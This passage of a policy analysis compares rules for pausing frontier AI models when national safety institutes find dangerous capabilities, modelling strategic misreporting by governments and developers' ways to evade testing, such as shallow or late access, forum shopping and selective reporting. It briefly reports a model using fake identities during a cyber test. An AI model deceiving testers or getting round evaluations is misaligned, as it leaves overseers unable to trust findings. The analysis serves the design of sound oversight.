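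This arrangement works only if the other institutes can test the model. Under Article 60, the lead authority must share the relevant information with its peers, who need it to write a reasoned objection. An AI agreement should also give them access to the model itself, early enough to run their own tests. The home government could still test first for a fixed number of days to protect its own systems. If it then kept the model from the others, it should lose its role as lead for that model, and the release should wait until the others have tested it.

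## Governments that report strategically

So far we have assumed that the institutes make only honest mistakes. But each institute belongs to a government that may gain from delaying a foreign model or protecting a domestic one. The decision rule determines how much damage a dishonest report can do.

### Two kinds of veto

A government has a veto over release if it can stop a model by itself, and a veto over a pause if it can prevent one by itself. The strictest-finding rule and the single-finding trigger give every member a veto over release, though under the trigger that veto is only provisional. A rule that requires all institutes to agree gives every member a veto over a pause. The lead-authority rule gives both vetoes to the home government alone.

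If a pause requires positive findings from at least *q* of *n* institutes, any *q* institutes can together force a pause, and any *n* − *q* + 1 can together prevent one.

| Positive findings needed | Members who can force a pause | Members who can prevent a pause |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 1 | 5 |
| Two of five | 2 | 4 |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 |
| Four of five | 4 | 2 |
| All five | 5 | 1 |

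With five governments reporting, the number needed to force a pause and the number needed to prevent one add up to six, so raising the quota makes it harder to force a pause and easier to prevent one. A quota of two, three or four stops any single government from forcing or preventing a pause alone. Only a quota of three also stops two governments from doing either together, which matters because allies often share an interest in the same developer.

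### Why a government might misreport

The most obvious motive is to slow down a rival. In June 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September Trump told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, 2026, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*). Beijing would be suspicious of an American finding that a Chinese model must be paused, even if it were correct, and Washington would react the same way to a Chinese finding about Claude.

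A government may also want to shield its own developer, since it gets much of the benefit of a release and may bear little of the harm.

The third motive is to keep an ability for the state. Intelligence agencies use undisclosed software flaws to break into foreign networks. The NSA reportedly kept one Windows flaw to itself for years, until somebody leaked its tool for exploiting the flaw and attackers used the tool in the WannaCry outbreak of 2017. A model that finds such flaws is more valuable to an agency when few others have it. The agency might want a positive finding that stops the public release but lets the developer keep supplying the government. Or it might prefer a negative finding, so that other countries don't learn what the model can do. In the United States, the NSA's director also sets the secret cyber threshold.

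No national institute is publicly known to have falsified a finding. CAISI's cyber result for GLM-5.2 agreed with AISI's, which is some evidence against distortion, though weaker because Britain is an American ally. Still, a rule that governments expect to last for years should work even when one of them is dishonest.

### Distortion without a false statement

An institute seldom needs to lie to get the answer it wants, because it can choose which tests to report. If it runs five independent tests, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, and reports that the model has crossed the threshold whenever any of them is positive, its overall false-alarm rate is 41%. The institute hasn't fabricated any result, but anyone who sees only the positive test can't tell how many others it ran.

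An institute that wants a negative finding can test less thoroughly. Suppose weak prompts and a small budget lower one institute's detection rate from 80% to 40%, while the other four stay at 80%. A three-of-five rule then detects 88.1% of crossings instead of 94.2%. This drop is half of what the institute could cause by never reporting a crossing, and the weak testing looks like an ordinary staff shortage.

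A government can report late to hold up a release under the strictest-finding rule or to let a provisional pause lapse. Classifying evidence is harder to challenge than delay. A government can declare that secret evidence proves the model crossed a threshold, or refuse to release logs that would prove it did, and it may have a legitimate security reason in either case.

False positive findings are usually easier to expose than false negative ones, because other institutes can ask to see what the model supposedly did.

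### One biased institute out of five

In the earlier example, each of the five institutes detected 80% of crossings and raised false alarms on 10% of harmless models. Now one of them ignores its evidence, while the other four report honestly and make independent errors. Each cell of the table gives the share of crossings detected, then the share of harmless models paused.

| Rule | The biased institute always reports a crossing | The biased institute never reports one |
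|---|---|---|
| One of five | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 34.4% |
| Two of five | 99.8% / 34.4% | 97.3% / 5.2% |
| Three of five | 97.3% / 5.2% | 81.9% / 0.4% |
| All five | 41.0% / 0.01% | 0% / 0% |
| Lead authority, if it is the biased institute | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

If one of five institutes always reports a crossing, a three-of-five rule requires only two of the four honest institutes to report one. If that institute never reports a crossing, the rule requires three of the four.

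If one positive finding is enough to trigger a pause, a single biased institute can pause every model but can do little to stop a dangerous one from being paused. A majority rule limits one institute's power to force or prevent a pause, although an institute that never reports a crossing still raises the share of missed crossings from 5.8% to 18.1%. If a lead authority decides, only its own bias affects the outcome.

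It may be unclear in advance which way an institute will lean. With a 10% prior probability of a crossing, the two-of-five quota has a better worst case than three of five if a missed crossing is more than about 17 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that ratio, three of five is safer. At a ratio of 100, the worst case is as bad as 326 false alarms per 1,000 models under two of five, 900 under one of five and 1,811 under three of five.

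A government that misreported on every model would soon lose all credibility, so it would probably report honestly on most models and lie about the few it cares about. The figures in the table apply in full to those few models, and get worse if an ally also misreports. If two institutes always report a crossing, a three-of-five rule pauses 27% of harmless models. If two never report one, the rule detects only 51% of crossings.

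### When honest institutes hold back their findings

Institutes can have a reason to misreport even if they all want the same outcome. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed this for juries that must be unanimous to convict.

Suppose a jury must be unanimous to convict, and one juror privately leans towards innocence. Her vote changes the verdict only if every other juror votes to convict. If they do, they have probably seen good evidence of guilt, so she may do better to join them. But if all the jurors reason this way, no one can tell from their votes what each of them thought, and the jury can convict a defendant whom several members privately believed innocent. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that requiring unanimity can lead to a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict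 an innocent defendant. Under the other rules they studied, including a simple majority, the probability of a mistake falls towards zero as the jury grows.

The strictest-finding rule requires unanimity for a release, so the same reasoning applies with the sides reversed. An institute with a positive finding affects the outcome only if the other four report negative ones. With a 10% prior, one positive and four negative findings leave a 0.2% probability of a crossing. If a missed crossing is five times as bad as a false alarm, pausing does more expected harm than releasing, and the institute would do better to withhold its finding.

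It can't always do so, though. If every institute suppressed every positive finding, silence would mean nothing, and each would want to speak up again. The balance lies where an institute with a positive finding is indifferent between reporting it and suppressing it. If each suppresses a share *s* of its positive findings, the condition is

(1/9) × (0.8/0.1) × ((0.2 + 0.8*s*)/(0.9 + 0.1*s*))⁴ × 5 = 1

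The factors are the prior odds, the institute's own positive finding, the silence of the other four and the cost ratio. The solution is *s* = 0.57, so each institute suppresses more than half of its positive findings. A similar calculation applies when all five must agree to a pause, but institutes then report some crossings they haven't found.

| Rule, at a cost ratio of 5 | Missed crossings | Harmless models paused |
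|---|---|---|
| One of five, honest reports | 0.03% | 41.0% |
| One of five, strategic reports | 12.5% | 19.6% |
| All five, honest reports | 67.2% | 0.001% |
| All five, strategic reports | 42.3% | 4.2% |
| Three of five, honest reports | 5.8% | 0.9% |

When governments report strategically, both unanimity rules miss more crossings and pause more harmless models than the majority rule does. Adding members doesn't fix the strictest-finding rule. With ten institutes instead of five, it misses 15.4% of crossings and still pauses 19.4% of harmless models.

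Strategic reporting does less total harm here than honest reporting under the same rule, because the institutes are correcting for a quota that doesn't suit the relative harm of the two errors. With a quota of three of five, they have nothing to correct. In this model, each institute does best by reporting honestly when they all agree on that relative harm and the quota is the best one for it. This is another reason to base the quota on the harm from each error, since an institute that disagrees with the quota can partly undo it by adjusting its findings.

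### Discussion before the vote

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) adds two features of real trials to the simple model: jurors can discuss the case before voting, and a jury that can't agree produces a mistrial. Coughlan found general conditions under which honest voting is then an equilibrium, meaning that no juror gains by changing only their own vote. When jurors vote honestly in this model, unanimity does better than any other voting rule.

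When a split vote causes a mistrial, a single juror can change the outcome whether the others all vote to convict or all vote to acquit. The juror can therefore no longer assume that everyone else believes the defendant is guilty. An equivalent rule for institutes would require unanimity for either a pause or a release, and more tests while the developer waits if the institutes disagreed. The five institutes in the running example would then have to keep testing, perhaps for months.

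Discussion helps most when the participants want the same thing. If all five institutes agree that two positive findings justify a pause, each has good reason to reveal its result. If one cares much more about missed crossings than the others, it may exaggerate its finding to persuade them. Governments with rival developers disagree even more sharply. In *Judging the Jury Vote*, Chen (2002) reports that Feddersen, whose later work looked at how voting rules affect discussion, said a unanimity rule appears to encourage discussion less than some people had thought.

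Laboratory evidence partly supports each side. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave groups of three or six people private clues about which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Under unanimity, about a third to a half of those whose clue pointed to the "innocent" jar still voted for the "guilty" one, roughly as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. When the experimenters added a straw poll, most people revealed their clue truthfully.

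Everyone in a group earned the same reward for a correct decision, so the experiment can't predict how governments with opposed interests would behave. But institutes can show each other a full transcript of the model completing an attack, which is an advantage over the participants, who could only state their clues.

### Making misreporting harder

A finding should count only if other institutes can inspect the evidence behind it. The institutes should register their planned tests before they receive the model, then hand over all the logs, including those from tests that found nothing. This stops an institute from running five tests and reporting one. Where the logs are too dangerous to publish, specialists from other institutes could read them at a secure site. If a government won't allow that, its institute should have no vote on the model, though the others could still follow up its warning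 with their own tests.

The best check on a false positive is to have an institute from another bloc reproduce the finding. If AISI confirmed an American finding about a Chinese model, Beijing would hardly consider the matter settled, but it might accept a confirmation from Singapore. Under the single-finding trigger, an institute that always reports a crossing can pause every harmless model. If reproduction stopped four in five unfounded findings, including other institutes' honest mistakes, the share of harmless models paused would fall to 26%, or to 7% if it stopped 19 in 20.

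Verifying a reported attack is difficult without access to the model. Anyone can run an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, but American developers are unlikely to give an unreleased model to an institute in Beijing. A foreign institute could still replay the recorded actions without the model, though this wouldn't prove that the model devised the attack. The developer could settle that by checking the logs against its own server records.

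To detect false negative findings, a neutral body could occasionally give every institute a model it knows has crossed the threshold, without telling them which one it is. An honest institute with an 80% detection rate would miss three such models in a row only 0.8% of the time. The check works only if the institutes can't recognise the models, and a government could still wait to lie until the release that matters most.

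Recusal, the practice of excluding a member with a conflict of interest, can backfire. If the home institute gives up its vote and a pause still needs three positive findings, the effect is the same as if it always voted against a pause, and detection falls to 81.9%. To avoid this, the quota has to fall to two of the remaining four, which detects 97.3% of crossings and pauses 5.2% of harmless models.

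Excluding the main rival's institute as well as the home institute wouldn't improve the panel's accuracy if the two vote in opposite directions, though it would look fairer. With three institutes left and a quota of two, the panel detects 89.6% of crossings and pauses 2.8% of harmless models, the same as a three-of-five rule when one member always votes for a pause and another always votes against it. If either institute would have voted honestly, recusing it loses a useful vote. Recused institutes should at least keep testing and sharing evidence, since the home institute often knows the model best.

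Penalties for repeated unsupported findings would have to allow for honest error. An honest institute with a 10% false-alarm rate that tests 20 harmless models has a 4% chance of making five or more mistaken positive findings. An institute that also falsely reports a crossing for half of the models it would otherwise clear will almost certainly reach five. Five mistaken positive findings in 20 tests would be a reasonable point at which to act, but 20 tests could take a year or more, and this rule would not catch a government that lies about only one important model.

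An institute should be penalized for withholding logs, editing results or reporting attacks that fail when somebody else replays them. A finding shouldn't count as unsupported just because other institutes interpret the same evidence differently. The best penalty is probably that, for a year, the institute can't start a pause alone but can still confirm the findings of others. A large fine could deter an institute from filing a correct but uncertain finding early, when a pause is most useful.

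### The US–China incident channel

Suspicion would be hardest to overcome between the United States and China, which have only begun to set up official ways of discussing AI risks. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for both, while China's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI". Neither passage mentions test findings, thresholds or pauses.

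Bessent came closest to the subject in a speech on 10 November, when he said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary didn't list such testing among the topics. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents they would have to report or what should happen after an alert.

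Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. By early December, no account had emerged of a separate session of the dialogue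 or of any procedure for the channel.

Under the published terms, neither the channel nor the dialogue covers test findings. The dialogue is for exchanging best practices, which concern methods, and the channel is for incidents. A finding that an unreleased model is dangerous is not an incident, because nothing has happened yet. The channel also seems to be for each government to report incidents involving its own models. If so, it would not cover a CAISI finding about Kimi K3, and reporting the danger would be left to China, which has the most to lose from a pause.

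The governments could extend the channel to findings by agreeing on what a message must contain, such as the threshold, the model version and logs that the other side can replay. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Institutes in both countries could, for example, test an older open-weight model and compare their findings. Neither government would have a reason to protect or attack such a model, so if the findings differed, the institutes could look for the cause in their methods before a dispute arose over a new model.

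## What each rule leads developers to do

Developers will adapt to a decision rule, as governments will. They also have an advantage over most institutes, because they usually decide who gets access to an unreleased model, when, and with how much help. No international rule is in force yet, so most of the responses here are predictions based on the incentives each rule would create.

### When one positive finding is enough

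Under the strictest-finding rule and the single-finding trigger, each additional institute that tests a model makes a pause more likely. At the earlier illustrative false-alarm rate of 10%, with independent errors, a harmless model has a 10% chance of a pause if one institute tests it and a 41% chance if five do. Even a developer that is sure its model is harmless therefore has a reason to limit how many institutes test it.

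A developer with a dangerous model gains less from this, since one good institute still catches 80% of crossings. To gain more, the developer would also have to make the remaining test shallow. If that institute gets the model late, with the filters on and no help from the company's engineers, its detection rate might fall to 40%. The model's chance of going ahead would then be 60%, compared with 0.03% when five institutes test it properly.

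Short tests are already normal. According to a November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release was two to three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5 and three to five weeks for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4 but didn't name the evaluators. The comparison mentions no external testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Much of this information comes from the companies' own survey answers. Nothing suggests that they chose these periods to avoid bad results, but a developer that wanted to do so could keep tests short without departing from normal practice.

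Late access helps the developer most under the single-finding trigger. An institute that receives a model four days before the developer publishes the weights may file its finding after thousands of people have downloaded them. Under the strictest-finding rule, the developer has to wait for every report, so giving access late delays its own release unless the reporting deadline is a fixed date. The deadline should therefore run from the day the institute receives the model.

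A developer could also leave a strict country's market. Suppose the strict country's institute wrongly reports a crossing for 30% of harmless models and the other four institutes do so for 5% each. The chance that at least one of them stops a harmless model is 43%, and it falls to 19% without the strict institute. If a pause costs $1 billion, that institute adds about $240 million to the expected cost of a launch, and the developer may be better off skipping any market worth less than that. In 2024 Meta kept its Llama models that handle images as well as text out of the EU and blamed the unpredictable regulatory environment, though that case did not involve a dangerous-capability finding. Skipping a market would not help if every member's institute could test a model and file a finding whether or not the developer sells it in that country.

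### Winning over the deciding institutes

A developer that faces a majority rule can concentrate on the institutes whose findings it can't predict. If two of the five are known to be strict and two lenient, the fifth decides the outcome, so the developer has a strong incentive to offer it early access, computing credits, help from its best engineers and a persuasive reading of any ambiguous logs. Much of this would improve the test, but it may also make the institute reluctant to disappoint a company that has helped it.

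Enlarging the panel may be easier. Suppose the developer invites two more institutes that only rerun familiar tests and each detect 20% of crossings. A majority is now four of seven, and the panel detects 81.3% of crossings instead of 94.2%. The developer can describe this as openness, since more governments than ever have tested its model. A minimum standard for voting institutes prevents developers from weakening the panel this way.

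The order of testing matters too. If the lenient institutes get the model first and publish their negative findings, the others may hesitate to contradict them. All the institutes should file sealed findings that become visible on the same day. (This can't apply to the single-finding trigger, where speed is the purpose.)

### Choosing and lobbying a home

Under the lead-authority rule, a developer needs to persuade only one institute. If lobbying cuts the home institute's detection rate from 80% to 40%, the share of missed crossings rises from 20% to 60%. Under a three-of-five rule, the same drop at one institute raises that share only from 5.8% to 11.9%.

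Moving abroad is expensive, and an established laboratory would lose staff by doing it, so it is more likely to threaten to move than to leave. A new company can choose more freely where to locate. The lobbying may rely on respectable arguments about jobs or about foreign rivals who won't pause, and the home government may already believe them.

The rule also has benefits, because a developer that knows which institute will decide can start working with it early in training, agree with it on what the tests should cover, and share secrets that it would never send to ten governments.

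### The reward for a safer model

A developer may be able to keep a model below a biological threshold by filtering dangerous material out of its training data. Filtering is worth paying for if it makes a pause much less likely, so the incentive to do it depends on the gap between a rule's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. If one positive finding out of five is enough to trigger a pause, keeping the model below the threshold cuts the chance of a pause from nearly 100% to 41%, or by 59 percentage points. The reduction is 93 points under a majority rule and 70 points under a lead authority.

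A rule that often pauses harmless models gives developers less reason to make their models harmless, which is a problem for supporters of the strictest rules.

Those rules do give developers the strongest reason to provide clear evidence. Suppose that sharing complete test logs and helping institutes find faults in their test environments halves the false positive rate, from 10% to 5%. If one positive finding out of five is enough for a pause, a harmless model's chance of being paused falls from 41% to 23%. The chance falls from 10% to 5% under a lead authority, and by less than one percentage point under a majority rule, where it was already very low. A strict rule would also give developers more reason to publish advice on valid testing, as they have begun to do with documents such as OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

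| Rule | How a developer can avoid a pause | Useful work it encourages | Reward for staying below the threshold | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest finding | Admit few institutes, keep tests shallow, skip strict markets | Clear evidence and complete logs | 59 points | Any member may test, and the deadline runs from access |
| Single-finding trigger | Give access late, release quickly, stall until the pause lapses | Logs that others can replay at once | 59 points for a first pause, 91 for one that needs a second positive finding | Minimum testing period before release |
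| Majority | Court undecided institutes, add weak ones | Safety work that convinces most testers | 93 points | Minimum standard for voters, sealed findings |
| Lead authority | Choose a lenient home and lobby it | Early, deep cooperation with one institute | 70 points | Home fixed when training starts, with a right of challenge |

Safety work can also pay for itself. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety may attract customers, partners and staff, and may give a company more influence over future regulation. They also note that mitigations are costly and that companies may fear falling behind rivals who skip them. A common rule removes some of that fear because it applies to the rivals too.

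### Forum shopping

Forum shopping means choosing the evaluator, country or order of testing most likely to give a favourable finding. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, analyse it as a three-stage game. The owner of a technology picks a certifier, the certifier studies the technology and may demand changes before endorsing it, and users then decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the technology, but its endorsement persuades more users. Owners of more attractive technologies can therefore use friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions.

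Suppose customers will buy an AI model only if they think the probability of a crossing is below 3%. A strict institute has the usual rates, while a lenient one detects 50% of crossings and raises false alarms on 2% of harmless models. If the probability starts at 10%, a negative finding from the strict institute lowers it to 2.4%, but one from the lenient institute lowers it only to 5.4%, so the developer needs the strict one. If the probability starts at 4% because of a good reputation, a negative finding from the lenient institute lowers it to 2.1%. The developer will then prefer the lenient institute because it clears the model 96% of the time, compared with 87% for the strict one.

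A friendly certifier therefore doesn't prove that a product is bad. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole found in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* that the bodies friendliest to technology owners tended to have the better standards. But the market restrains lenient certifiers only while users need convincing. If one institute's clearance makes a release legal everywhere, the developer can pick the most lenient institute. Customers may not mind, because most of the victims of a cyberattack or a pandemic would be other people.

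A crossing is more likely to be missed if the developer can try again. Suppose a system of mutual recognition accepts a clearance from any one institute, and a developer goes from institute to institute until it gets one. A crossing is then caught only if every institute finds it. If each institute independently has an 80% chance of finding it, the probability that all five do is 0.8⁵, or 32.8%. With ten institutes it is 10.7%. Ordinary testing errors are enough to cause this, even if nobody is lenient or dishonest.

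A clearance obtained this way is also very weak evidence. If the prior probability of a crossing is 10%, the clearance lowers it only to 7.0%, whereas a single negative finding with no second chance lowers it to 2.4%. If the developer had to disclose that two institutes reported positive findings before a third cleared the model, the probability would be 61%.

Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, study what happens when certifiers keep rejections secret. Sellers often apply to a demanding certifier first and move down the ranking after each refusal. Bond issuers have done something similar with credit ratings. When an issuer disliked a proposed rating and lost its appeal, it could pay the agency a "break-up fee", and the agency might never publish the rating.

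Farhi and colleagues find that publishing every rejection benefits sellers and can leave buyers less informed. One likely reason is that sellers who fear a public refusal may never approach the demanding certifier. Their model assumes that audits of the same kind always produce the same result, so a seller gains nothing by repeating one. Tests of AI models have a lot of random error, which makes disclosure more valuable here. The finding is still a good reason for the agreement, rather than the developer, to determine which institutes test a model.

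### Submitting evidence again and again

A developer can also stay with one institute and keep bringing it new evidence. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model this with drug approval in mind. In their model, a company pays for research whose results are public. The company wants approval whether or not the product is good, while the regulator wants to approve only good products. The company applies once the evidence is favourable enough and gives up if the evidence becomes too unfavourable.

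How much research a company does depends on whether it can apply again after a refusal. If it can apply only once, it stops at the point where the regulator is indifferent between approving and refusing. For a regulator that considers a missed crossing 20 times as bad as a false alarm, that point is a 4.8% probability of a crossing. If the regulator can keep asking for more research, it demands stronger evidence, but the company then gives up sooner when early results are bad. If the regulator instead commits in advance to a slightly lower standard, the company benefits, and so does the regulator, because the company does more research before giving up.

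Institutes should state beforehand what evidence would end a pause, and avoid adding requirements later. Henry and Ottaviani find that letting the company apply for approval only once can be best for society when research is expensive. That conclusion is less convincing for a biological threshold, where one wrong approval could do far more harm than abandoning any amount of research.

Their results don't require the company to publish everything, but the regulator must at least see how long the research lasted. Otherwise the company could keep testing and submit only the good results, just as an institute could run five tests and report one. In an experiment described in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, researchers who could choose their samples strategically to win approval did so largely as theory predicted, and they always benefited. A developer that submits its own tests should have to list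 every run, with dates.

### How to count a missing finding

All of this is easier when access is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its members do outside assessments "where appropriate". The EU's Code of Practice goes further and asks signatories to use independent evaluators, but it excuses those that can't find any after reasonable efforts or whose model is already proven comparably safe. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

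A decision rule must therefore specify whether to ignore an institute's missing finding, count it as negative or count it as positive. The table covers a panel of five under majority rule. Each cell gives the share of crossings detected, then the share of harmless models paused.

| Institutes with access | Missing findings ignored | Counted as negative | Counted as positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 94.2% / 0.9% | 94.2% / 0.9% | 94.2% / 0.9% |
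| Four | 81.9% / 0.4% | 81.9% / 0.4% | 97.3% / 5.2% |
| Three | 89.6% / 2.8% | 51.2% / 0.1% | 99.2% / 27.1% |
| Two | 64.0% / 1.0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| One | 80.0% / 10.0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

Counting missing findings as negative is the worst choice, because a developer that admits only two institutes can never be made to pause. Ignoring missing findings is better, but a developer with a dangerous model could still lower the chance of a pause by choosing how many institutes to admit. It would admit two, since both must then report a crossing to trigger a pause. With a quorum of three it would admit four, because a two-two tie means no pause. If ties lead to a pause instead, four institutes detect 97.3% of crossings, and admitting four no longer helps the developer.

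Counting missing findings as positive gives the developer a reason to let every institute test the model. A harmless model's chance of a pause falls from 27.1% when three institutes test it to 0.9% when all five do. But an institute could force a pause by refusing to test. A missing finding should therefore count as positive only if the developer or its home government withheld the model. If an institute had proper access and didn't finish, the panel should ignore the missing finding.

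The same approach would be too harsh where one positive finding is enough to stop a release, because excluding a single institute would then have the same effect. With ten members, the developer would have to give an unreleased model to all ten. A milder version would hold the release until an agreed number of institutes have tested the model. Under a lead authority, only the home institute's finding counts, so the release should be delayed if that finding is missing.

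The rule also has to define access precisely, for example as four weeks with the filters off. The access period should restart after a major update because, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), companies frequently update their systems without letting outsiders reassess the risk. Otherwise a developer could have a weak version cleared and release a stronger one under the same name.

### Evaluators inside the company

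In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier AI companies promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. This could make it much harder for companies to limit evaluators to late, shallow testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version miss dangers that arise earlier, while the company is already using the model internally.

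More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set out what such evaluators need in an open letter on 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It has five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent, keep editorial control and accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings.
- Each company hosts several evaluation organisations and lets them say how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of its staff.
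- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with only limited and temporary redactions.
- Companies don't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and funding continues even when the conclusions are unwelcome.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, with exceptions for customers' data.

The ban on contingent pay would stop a developer from buying a favourable finding. The freedom to report disagreement would also make it harder to hide an unfavourable one. National institutes need the protection against retaliation as much as evaluators paid by developers do, because they depend on developers for access to models, though not for money. If an institute loses access after a positive finding, an agreement could treat the model as withheld, so that the next missing finding would count against the developer.

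The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes an important distinction, because an evaluator working inside a company may still run the wrong test, or none. Under any decision rule, an institute's presence there should not count until it has tested the model against the agreed threshold. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

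Reporting would also need to be faster than currently proposed. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate a concern. Quarterly reports would be too slow to help during a 14-day pause, so the escalation route should lead directly to a national institute that can reproduce the result and file a finding.

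### What developers have done so far

There is no public proof that a developer has denied an institute access because of an unfavourable finding. The closest case is Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic withheld from AISI after the institute found Mythos 5 using fake identities in a cyber test. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reports that the company did not explain the decision or link it to those findings. American restrictions would explain the decision at least as well.

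OpenAI has given evaluators less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised, though again no unfavourable test result explains the shortfall. On 12 September he pledged employee-level access, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four independent assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of the pledge.

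Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) provides the best evidence on how developers respond to bad news. It covers 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identifies 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the company had published no specific and proportionate response that it attributed to the finding, though companies may have fixed some problems quietly. Among a wider set of 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented effect on policy, but only one case involved binding action.

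These figures are a poor guide to how developers would behave under a binding rule. A company that can ignore a positive finding has little reason to prevent it, but evasion would become worthwhile if the finding could stop a release. The absence of proven evasion today is therefore only mildly reassuring.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, and some of them cite what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one, but only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on terms that others can verify. None of them has specified what would start such a pause, what would end it or who would settle a dispute.

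## Writing the procedure and running a disputed case through it

A dispute over a model involves several decisions, which can follow different rules. A two-stage procedure can combine parts of all four rules. A credible finding from one institute can start a short hold. Other institutes can then re-test the model and decide whether the hold becomes a long pause. The home government, which usually has the power to stop the developer, can enforce both the hold and the pause, and every government can still close its own market to the model.

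An agreement on the pause procedure has to settle eight matters: the scope of the pause, the standard of evidence, the deadlines, who re-tests the model, who votes, what happens if nobody acts, how the pause ends, and how to protect secrets. Each has at least two reasonable options.

### Scope and evidence

The pause can cover the whole model or only the dangerous activity. Outsiders can easily check a full pause, and nobody has to argue about which tasks count as cyberattacks. A narrow pause is much less disruptive. In August 2026, when OpenAI suspected that its model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" cyber threshold, it paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

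A narrow pause works only if the developer can separate the dangerous activity from everything else. The June order against Anthropic covered foreign nationals, but the company could comply only by disabling the models for everyone, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* points out. An agreement could make the narrow pause the default and require developers to show before release that they can carry one out. Developers that couldn't would face a pause of the whole model.

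The standard of evidence can be that testers cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, or that they have demonstrated that it has. OpenAI used both for Astra, and the first, weaker standard let it act 25 days sooner. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was Critical, after the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

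But OpenAI was pausing its own work at its own expense. If an institute could file whenever it was unable to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it could file against almost any frontier model, because no test proves that a model lacks an ability. Institutes should need at least one logged success to start a hold, and a reproduced success for a long pause.

### Deadlines and re-tests

A fixed deadline lets the developer plan and limits what anyone can gain by delaying, while an extendable one gives institutes time for difficult tests. Governments may insist on short deadlines. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) says an early draft of the June executive order reportedly asked developers for up to 90 days of access before release. Trump reportedly worried that the draft would hold American companies back against Chinese rivals,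 and the signed version allows 30 days.

OpenAI needed 25 days to settle its doubts about its own model, so 14 days is tight for outsiders. That may be enough time if they check a recorded attack and try a few new tasks instead of repeating a whole evaluation. The best compromise is probably a fixed 14-day period in which the clock stops while anyone withholds the model or the logs.

Replies need deadlines too. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation.

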